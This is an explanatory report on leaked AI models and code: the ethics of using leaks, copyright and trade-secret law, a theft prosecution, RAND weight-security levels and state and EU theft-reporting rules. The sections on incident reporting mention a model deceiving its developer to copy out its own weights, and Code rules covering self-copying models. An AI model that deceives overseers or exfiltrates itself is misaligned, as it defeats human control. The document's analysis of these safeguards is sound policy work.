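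Vetted research access addresses a different complaint, that outsiders can't check a company's claims. The company chooses the testers and may limit what they publish, so such access works best when a contract or law guarantees their right to report bad results.

People who want a model's weights can campaign for companies to publish models they no longer sell. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users asked the company to release it. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, which its founder, Elon Musk, described as the company's best model of the previous year. The files came to about 500 GB, running the model required eight large GPUs, and the licence prohibited using it to train other models. Researchers could still examine a model that had recently been a commercial product, and nobody had to break a promise by leaking it.

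A retired model can still be unsafe to publish, because it may have memorised private information or share weaknesses with its replacement. Its owner can test for both problems, and can wait until lawful open-weight models are about as capable, when publication would add little danger. A company that isn't ready to publish can at least keep the weights, which leaves it free to release them later. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

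### Using what somebody else leaked

A person who downloads leaked files did not break into anything or betray an employer. Scientists have argued for years about whether that makes using leaked data acceptable, mostly in cases involving stolen passwords, hacked databases and diplomatic cables. Thomas and colleagues define data of illicit origin as data exposed through a security flaw, an unintended disclosure or an unauthorised leak. The NovelAI case fits the first description, Claude Code the second and Miqu the third.

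*Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) points out that using such data may be lawful, because the researchers had no part in the hack, and still need an ethical justification. Thomas and colleagues examined the five excuses that researchers give most often. Two of them are poor. Earlier publications using the same data don't prove that a new use is right, and a file being public doesn't mean that people may do anything with it. The other three can succeed under certain conditions:

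- The research does no additional harm. This requires secure storage and no attempt to identify people.
- Criminals already have the data, so defenders need it too. This works if the defence prevents more harm than the research causes.
- The research is impossible without the data. This works only if the results also matter to the public.

*It's Not Stealing If You Need It* (Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, 2012) records a panel on which computer scientists disagreed about whether researchers should use stolen data. Joseph Bonneau, who studied leaked passwords, thought their scientific value was too great to ignore. He proposed borrowing the rules of ethical hacking, which are to do no harm, tell the affected company and get outside review. Sonia Chiasson would let researchers use stolen data only if they could show that doing so would cause the victims no conceivable harm, and she refused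 to trade a few people's interests for the greater good. David Dittrich warned that if researchers can avoid review by calling stolen data "public", people may start stealing data for them to use.

A leaked model differs from a list of passwords in ways that this literature doesn't fully cover. Thomas and colleagues note that ethics boards generally consider harm to people and the environment, not to companies. A board would therefore give little weight to a developer's lost sales but a lot to private details that the model had memorised. It might also approve a project on a dangerous model because the work involves no human subjects, and miss the risk that the university's copy gets stolen. Stuart Schechter, another of the panellists, said more generally that following the rules is no substitute for thinking about who might object and why.

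A safety researcher can usually defend reading leaked source code to check a claim that affects users. Barbaste and colleagues did something similar with Claude Code and disclosed that they relied on a leaked snapshot. A researcher who does this should report any security flaw to the company before publishing it, and quote only the lines that support the finding.

Testing leaked weights needs a stronger reason. Researchers should use an open-weight model or an approved login instead if either would answer the same question. Two social scientists, Poor and Davidson, faced a similar choice after a hacker published the entire database of Patreon, a crowdfunding site they were studying. They decided not to use it, partly because they could collect what they needed from the public website and partly because they couldn't avoid seeing private messages. The case for testing is much stronger if criminals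 are already using the leaked model and hospitals or banks need to know what to expect. Researchers should then work on a machine with no internet connection, share the files with nobody, ask for outside review and never pay for a copy.

A safety researcher who tests a leaked model can let others check her work without sharing the weights or any dangerous answers the model gave. Thomas and colleagues describe a team that analysed the source code of 151 malware samples and shared only measurements of the code. The safety researcher could likewise publish scores and a general description of her tests.

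She also has to ask whether the files are what the uploader says they are. Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (2020), advise researchers to find out, and then explain to readers, how the data got out, whether the leaker had a reason to alter it or release only part of it, and which laws the leak broke. Work on Numbat would fail the authenticity check. Even genuine files can mislead. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of leaked criminal software that no longer matched what criminals used, because someone had removed the code's disguises.

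A journalist's main justification for using leaked material is public interest, and the Panama Papers are a good model. In 2015 somebody leaked the internal database of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm, to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The newspaper shared the material with an international group of reporters, who worked on it securely and published their findings the following year. Europol later used the data to identify 3,500 criminals among the firm's clients. Other clients had done nothing wrong, so reporters have good reason to select what they publish.

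A reporter who receives leaked AI documents can follow the same practice. If the leak consists of weights, she can report that it happened and ask an expert whether the files look genuine, but readers don't need a link to them. Well-meaning journalists can still expose files by accident. WikiLeaks at first gave Manning's unedited cables only to selected journalists, some of whom later published a password they believed had been temporary. The password opened a copy already circulating on a file-sharing network, and the unedited cables became public.

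A rival's engineer has the weakest claim to use leaked files. He wants to save his employer time and money at the expense of the company that lost them, and the public doesn't need him to use them. He also can't forget what he has read, which is why the GNU Project told its contributors to stay away from Unix source code. Claw Code's developers did the opposite. Reading a news article about a leaked feature is different, because the engineer learns only what everyone else knows and still has to build the feature himself. If his company needs to know whether a leaked flaw affects its own customers, it can ask security staff who don't build the competing product.

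Using leaked weights in a product is worse than reading leaked code, because the product depends on the stolen work every time it runs. A hobbyist who tries an old leaked model at home does far less harm to its owner, but he still has to consider what the model might reveal about other people, and he shouldn't pass it on.

A hosting platform has the most influence over how far a leak spreads. The fact that other sites already have a leaked file is a weak excuse for hosting it, because an easy download on a well-known website will reach many people who would never have searched for it. In 2016, someone released the source code of Mirai, a program that takes over household devices and uses them for attacks. Many new networks of hijacked devices soon appeared.

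Thomas and colleagues contrast two websites that handled stolen passwords. LeakedSource sold access to them, and the police shut it down and arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned tells people whether their own details have leaked but never shows anyone a password. A platform that hosts AI models can make a similar distinction by removing a leaked model's weights while keeping articles, test results and discussion about it online. If the model is dangerous, the platform shouldn't wait for the owner to complain before removing the weights. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of the file to recognise exact copies, although a small change to the file would defeat that check.

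Platforms should by default leave up documents that reveal a safety failure, because the company has a motive to suppress them. Before removing them, the platform should ask whether the company is objecting to the release of private information or dangerous details, which the uploader could black out, or only to embarrassment. It should also check how much a takedown notice would remove, because a notice that covers a whole network of copies, as Anthropic's did on GitHub, can take down lawful work too.

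## Who owns leaked weights and code in law?

A company that finds its files on a public website usually sends a takedown notice, which is a copyright complaint. This works well for source code its employees wrote but is much less certain to work for weights, because it is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in them. Trade-secret law fits weights better, but its protection weakens as a leak spreads. Contracts bind only people who agreed to them, and computer-crime laws apply only to people who entered a system without permission.

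### Copyright in weights

In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human author. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights probably don't qualify. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI model to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too. US law also excludes processes and methods of operation from copyright, and a file of weights is in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

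Copyright can cover files that people can't read. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright. But that reasoning may not extend to weights, because object code is a mechanical translation of text that programmers wrote, and weights have no such text behind them. A court might still find enough human choice for copyright in a model whose developer had shaped its behavior in fine detail.

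Developers have a few other arguments, none of them strong. They could call the weights a compilation of the training data, but they own little of that data, and the United States has no separate right in databases. They could point to passages of their own writing that the model has memorised, but this would concede that a model can contain copies of its training texts, which would help the authors suing them. The code that runs the model is probably copyrightable, but other code can replace it, as llama.cpp did for LLaMA.

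If weights have no copyright, their licences are much weaker. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe. Without copyright, its restrictions survive only as a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page, but anyone who finds a re-uploaded copy may never see them. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that recreate a right copyright law withholds. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use.

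Takedown notices can work for a while without a valid copyright, because no judge checks them. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the person who posted the file can send a counter-notice, and the website must restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the original notice sues. A developer that sues over weights risks a ruling that it owns no copyright in any of its models. Meta gave up on its LLaMA notices as copies multiplied and people began contesting the notices. Senders owe damages under the act if they knowingly misrepresent that something infringes, but that is hard to prove while the law on weights is unsettled.

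### Other people's works inside the weights

A model's weights may contain copies of other people's works, whether or not the developer owns a copyright in the weights themselves. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this issue a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", which in UK law includes an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible file can be an "article". But she held that "an infringing copy must be a copy", as quoted in Barry Sookman's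 *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored any of Getty's pictures.

On 16 December 2025 the same judge allowed Getty to appeal. She called the point "both novel and important" and said the appeal had a real prospect of success, according to the hearing transcript (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of the model brings weights into the United Kingdom. If Getty wins, publishing weights could therefore be riskier there than selling access to the same model from servers abroad.

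In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court compared the original lyrics with the models' responses to simple prompts and concluded that the models had memorised them. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats this memorisation as reproduction under German law because the text is physically fixed in the model and people can make it perceptible indirectly. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists the case as pending before the higher court. OpenAI appealed in early December, and MME (2026) expects that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

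The Munich court ruled the same way on 31 July 2026 against Suno, an American music generator, over six well-known songs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the judges distinguished the case from American decisions that favored AI companies, in which the models had not reproduced the works for users. Suno is considering an appeal.

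The London and Munich rulings differ largely because the evidence differed. Stable Diffusion's weights held no copies of Getty's pictures, whereas OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics. A London judge who saw the same proof of memorisation might also find that the model contained a copy.

If the Munich rulings stand, a songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorised could have a stronger copyright claim against someone who hosts the leaked weights in Germany than the company that trained the model would.

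### Code that an AI wrote

Source code is normally easy to protect by copyright, but the human-authorship rule makes it harder to protect code written by an AI model. In the leading US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

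The ruling does not settle how much a person must contribute when working with an AI. The Copyright Office will register a work that is partly AI-generated, but the applicant has to disclaim the AI's parts. Writing prompts usually does not count as authorship.

Two blogs apply this rule to the leaked Claude Code and reach opposite conclusions. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a wshoffner.dev post by a self-described non-lawyer, argues that Anthropic has undermined its own claim to the code. It cites Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said in January 2026 that Claude wrote all of his code, and a company spokesperson who said Claude wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Trained on Everyone's Copyright* calls the code "almost certainly copyrightable" because human engineers wrote it, which is hard to reconcile with those statements.

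Anthropic probably owns the copyright in part of the code. If people wrote even a tenth of the 512,000 lines, they wrote about 51,000, which is still a large program. They may also have edited, selected and arranged much of what Claude produced. Anthropic could therefore probably justify a complaint against someone who posted the whole program, but would have trouble justifying one against someone who took a single function that Claude had written. Before suing in the United States over an American work, a company must apply to register it, and Anthropic's application would have to disclose which parts an AI generated.

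The outcome could differ in the United Kingdom, where an older rule gives copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements for creating it. The government has consulted on abolishing that rule.

### Rewriting the leaked code

Both blogs are wrong to treat Claw Code, the overnight Python rewrite, as beyond Anthropic's reach just because it is in a different programming language. US copyright gives owners control over translations and other adaptations, so converting a program line by line from TypeScript to Python can infringe. A rewriter may copy what the program does but not how it is written.

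The standard American method for separating the two comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), decided by a federal appeals court in New York. An Altai programmer had used code from his former employer, Computer Associates, in about 30 per cent of an Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the code away and had other programmers, who had not seen it, rewrite those parts from a description of what they did. The judges compared the programs in three steps:

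1. break the original down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines;
2. remove ideas, anything that efficiency or compatibility dictates, and anything already in the public domain;
3. compare what is left with the new program.

The courts found that Altai's rewritten program did not infringe copyright, but Altai had to pay damages for the earlier version. The appeals court also told the lower court to reconsider the trade-secret claim, so even a careful rewrite had not ended the dispute.

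No law requires a clean room. Using one provides evidence that any similarities between the programs come from their shared function. Someone who has read the original can still write a lawful replacement, but will find it harder to show that they copied nothing protected.

When an AI does the rewriting, a court would want to know what material it was given. If someone gave it the leaked files, it is in the same position as a programmer who has read them. Claw Code's makers say they studied the leaked code directly, so they can't argue that they kept the rewriting separate from it. Their defense would have to rest on how the two programs compare.

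Two AI models could replace the two teams in a clean room. One would describe what the original program does, and the other would write a new program from that description after a person had checked that the description contained none of the original code. But the second model must not have seen the original in training. That will become harder to ensure, because copies of Claude Code are all over the internet and developers rarely publish their training data.

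The human-authorship rule also applies to rewriters. If Codex wrote most of Claw Code, Claw Code's makers may own little of it, and anyone could copy the parts Codex wrote.

### Trade secrets and what a leak destroys

Unreleased weights easily qualify as trade secrets, which don't need a human author. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's directive of the same year sets a similar test, which the United Kingdom has kept.

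Reasonable measures need not be perfect. Courts consider measures such as access limits, encryption, and confidentiality agreements with staff and customers. Mistral could give its model to a few companies in confidence without losing the secret, but Meta, which sent LLaMA to a large number of researchers, would have found it harder to claim that the model was a secret. According to wshoffner.dev, Anthropic had exposed nearly 3,000 internal files days before the Claude Code leak. A court might count that against the company in a dispute over the code, though it would be poor evidence of how Anthropic guards its weights.

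Trade secret protection ends once the information becomes generally known, even if a thief published it. Andrew Bunner had reposted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and the film industry's licensing body got a court order against him. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned the order because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. The judges added that a brief or obscure posting does not necessarily destroy a secret. In California, an owner who acts within hours therefore has a real chance of saving the secret, but after a month on file-sharing networks it is probably gone.

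A leak ends trade secret protection only for what it reveals. LLaMA's weights didn't disclose Meta's training code, and Claude Code's source didn't disclose how Anthropic trains its models, so those secrets remain protected.

People who took no part in the theft can be liable too. The US act bars people from acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. The EU directive covers people who "ought" to have known. A letter from the owner is often enough to establish knowledge, so a company that received stolen material innocently may have to stop using it once the letter arrives.

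The law treats accidental leaks more leniently. Someone who receives a secret by mistake is liable under the US act only if they learned, before materially changing their position, that it was secret and had been released by mistake. A developer who had built a product on Claude Code's source before hearing of the error might have used this defence, but almost nobody could have used it after the first day of news coverage.

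Trade-secret law also gives owners little power over American websites. It has no takedown procedure, and a separate US law, Section 230, generally shields websites from civil claims over what their users post. The shield excludes intellectual-property claims, but Congress provided that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count as an intellectual-property law for this purpose. In 2018 a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed a trade-secret claim against the job-review site Glassdoor on that basis. These limits help explain why companies send copyright notices even for files that copyright may not cover.

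xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold a company responsible for what its new employees took from a competitor. xAI sued in federal court in San Francisco in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of hiring its staff to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a new one. xAI had described former employees copying files before they left, but it had not alleged enough to suggest that OpenAI told them to do so or used what they took.

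### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime in the United States, and the best-known AI case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying documents three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, but did not include weights. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that the trial concerned 105 documents, and that prosecutors said Ding had told investors he could build a supercomputer like Google's.

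In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, compared with 10 for theft, and requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to Chinese officials. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

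Ding faced up to 70 years in prison on the theft counts alone. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five entities.

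The case shows that US prosecutors can convict an insider who copies AI secrets, but the penalty was far below the maximum. Such a penalty might do little to deter an engineer weighing a large offer from a competitor. The sanctions could matter more to the firms that hope to benefit, because they can cut those firms off from American customers and banks.

### Computer crime and contract

The main US law against computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a system, or part of one, without permission. It mostly doesn't cover what people do with files they were allowed to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken the act by searching a database in exchange for money, because his job gave him access to it. So an engineer whose job includes opening the weights might not break the act by copying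 them, but would break it by using a colleague's login.

The law is less clear on whether guessing a web address counts as intrusion. One member of the group that collected iPad users' email addresses from AT&T was convicted under the act, but in 2014 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The outsiders who used Mythos would have a weaker defence, since they reportedly also used a contractor's access. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime.

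Contracts fill some of the gaps. Employees promise confidentiality, and customers accept terms of use that often forbid them to train competing models on the model's answers. Henderson and Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce all of these bans. Trade-secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, and US courts disagree about whether a contract can prohibit it. Terms of use also do not bind a third party who trains a model on answers that customers have posted online. In January 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

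### Four people and one leaked model

Suppose an engineer at a California company copies the weights of an unreleased model and posts them on a message board. A stranger reposts them on a popular website, a hobbyist downloads and runs them at home, and a firm sells a writing assistant built on them. The stranger, the hobbyist and the firm have never dealt with the company.

The engineer is in the most trouble. She has broken her employment contract and US trade-secret law, and she could face the same criminal charge as Ding. Destroying the secret by publishing it doesn't excuse her, because the company can claim the value it lost. The computer-crime charge depends on whether she was allowed to open the file.

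The stranger's liability depends mostly on when he reposts the file. If he does it on the first evening, when a few dozen people have it and the message board is full of talk of a theft, he has reason to know the weights are stolen and is helping to destroy a secret that still exists. A California court could order him to stop and to pay damages. If he does it three months later, after 50,000 downloads, he can argue, as Bunner did, that nothing secret remains. He can also answer a copyright notice with a counter-notice and leave the company to decide whether to sue. In Germany he might also be liable to songwriters if the model has memorised their lyrics.

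The hobbyist can also break US trade-secret law just by downloading the weights, if they are still secret and he knows where they came from. But a company would struggle to find him and would recover very little. German law allows private copying of some works, but not from an obviously unlawful source, so he couldn't rely on that exception for any lyrics in the file.

The firm is the best target for a lawsuit because it has money, sells openly and can hardly claim ignorance after the news coverage. If it made $5 million from the stolen weights, a US court could award that sum plus up to twice as much again for wilful misuse, bringing the total to as much as $15 million. The EU directive also prohibits selling goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or ought to have known about the theft. In the United Kingdom, if Getty wins on appeal, the firm could face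 copyright claims over the training data if it imported the weights to sell its product.

In the United States, a firm has a much better defence if it starts using leaked weights only after they have become common knowledge. If it started earlier, a court can still make it pay for the head start it gained while the weights were secret.

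## What must developers do to prevent and report the theft of weights?

A lawsuit can punish someone who steals a model's weights and keep some businesses from using them, but it can't recover the copies, so preventing the theft matters far more. Until recently, each developer decided for itself how well to guard its weights. The European Union and three American states now have laws that require large developers to have a security plan but mostly let them choose how strong it is. The American laws also don't require a company to report a theft until the stolen model has hurt someone or done enormous damage.

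### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for judging a developer's security. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what that attacker has |
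|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

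A developer that moves from SL3 to SL4 has to withstand attacks with ten times the budget, and the step from SL4 to SL5 raises that budget another hundredfold. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at detailed requirements, aims only for protection that "could plausibly thwart" attacks at that level.

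A developer also has to defend every route to the weights, because a thief can succeed through a single undefended one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack.

### What developers promise

RAND's scale measures protection, and developers use their safety frameworks to decide which models need which level. These frameworks describe which dangerous abilities developers test for and what they will do if they find one. At least 12 companies had published a framework by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

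Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. SL2 seems low for a model that could help make a weapon, since a criminal gang could probably defeat it. Google presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own security may well be better.

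Anthropic uses its own scale, and in May 2025 it announced that it had put its "ASL-3" protections in place for Claude Opus 4. They are meant to stop criminal groups and most corporate spies, but not highly sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the standard about a week earlier, so that the protections no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that process the weights. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that RAND's SL3 does cover insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It argued that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone.

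OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires a set of security controls for any model the company rates "High" in a dangerous field. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025. If a model reached the next rating, "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out what protection would be enough. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security could keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

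All of these companies assess their own security, and none claims in these documents that it could stop a determined operation by a leading state, the attacker with the most to gain from stealing a model in secret.

### What happened in 2026

The year's known incidents suggest that companies guard weights better than their other systems. Outsiders used Mythos through a contractor's access, and a packaging mistake exposed Claude Code's source, but neither incident leaked the weights.

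In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which the company said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

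Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts, because a dramatic break-in is good publicity for a security start-up and bad publicity for a company preparing to sell shares. The part they agree on is still worrying, because a small firm working for half a day has far fewer resources than the attacker RAND envisions for SL3. But the agents entered business systems, which companies normally keep apart from the computers that hold the weights, so the intrusion is weak evidence about Anthropic's model security. It is unknown whether the agents could have gone further.

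That separation isn't always complete. The speaker in *Security* said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected them to confine weights to data centres over time. Outsiders have no good way to check each company's progress.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

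SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company that promised SL2 and achieved it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could face a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although customers and critics can see what they promise. The law also doesn't define "unreleased". A company could argue that a model it sells through its website has been released, even though nobody outside the company has the weights. A court would probably reject that argument, given the purpose of the rule.

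A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". This provision therefore doesn't require a developer to report stolen weights if the theft has not yet killed or injured anyone.

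A theft could become reportable in two other ways. The first is if it leads to harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a stolen model carrying out a cyberattack by itself and causing more than $1 billion in damage. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count towards that total, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The second is if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. So a company would probably have to report a model that tricked its engineers in order to copy out its own weights, but not a person who took the same file.

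Developers must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft that has only threatened lives, because such a theft isn't yet a critical safety incident.

New York's rule was originally broader. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that the first version of the state's RAISE Act counted the loss of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A company might therefore have had to report a theft before it hurt anyone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, moved closer to California's law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now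 has the same condition of death or bodily injury, which should almost never be met. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day. It repeats the injury condition and the 72-hour deadline, and reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

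Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, auditors may see unredacted documents and must assess a company's internal controls. They check the company against its own framework, so they could catch one that promised SL3 and delivered SL2, but they couldn't fail a company for promising too little.

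The public may not hear about a theft even when the developer must report it, because all three states keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries. Federal securities rules could make the theft public sooner. A company listed on a US stock exchange must generally tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of its best model would very likely be material.

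The state laws' rules on theft also cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) argues that research know-how can be just as valuable and is harder to contain, since an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Linwei Ding's theft from Google involved no weights, so the provisions on exfiltration would not require a developer to report a similar theft today.

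### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it. Recital 115, an explanatory passage, says developers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, among other things. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

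A voluntary Code of Practice explains what "adequate" means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

Signatories to the Code must name the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The outside group is almost identical to RAND's SL3 attacker, so the Code sets a minimum that the American laws lack. In the text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the definition of insider threats also covers accidental leaks and a model that tries to copy itself.

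Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code counts unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as exfiltration, whether or not the intruder took a copy. After the first report, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

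A company reluctant to report a theft could argue that it isn't a serious incident under the AI Act. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that theft is not on the list. The Code also gives the act's definitions priority over its own. The argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code plainly mentions exfiltration, but it could work for a company that never signed.

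A signatory's commitment to guard its weights ends when it publishes them, because they can no longer be stolen, but most of its other duties continue. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. The signatory must judge the risks acceptable before it publishes, and must choose safeguards that suit how it releases the model, including some resistance to hostile fine-tuning.

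The Code also excuses signatories from guarding a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't require those weights to have been released lawfully. On a literal reading, a leak of one company's leading model would excuse every other signatory from guarding its weaker models. The drafters can hardly have intended that, and Article 55 would still require adequate security.

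### One theft under each law

Suppose a large American company operates in all three states and has signed the EU Code. On 1 March 2027 it discovers that a criminal gang has copied the weights of its best model. On 10 April it learns that the gang used the copy to attack a hospital, and that a patient died as a result.

| Law | Report due for the theft alone | Report due after the death |
|---|---|---|
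| California, SB 53 | None | By 25 April (15 days) |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | By 13 April (72 hours) |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None | By 13 April (72 hours) |
| EU AI Act, following the Code | By 6 March (5 days) | By 20 April (10 days) |

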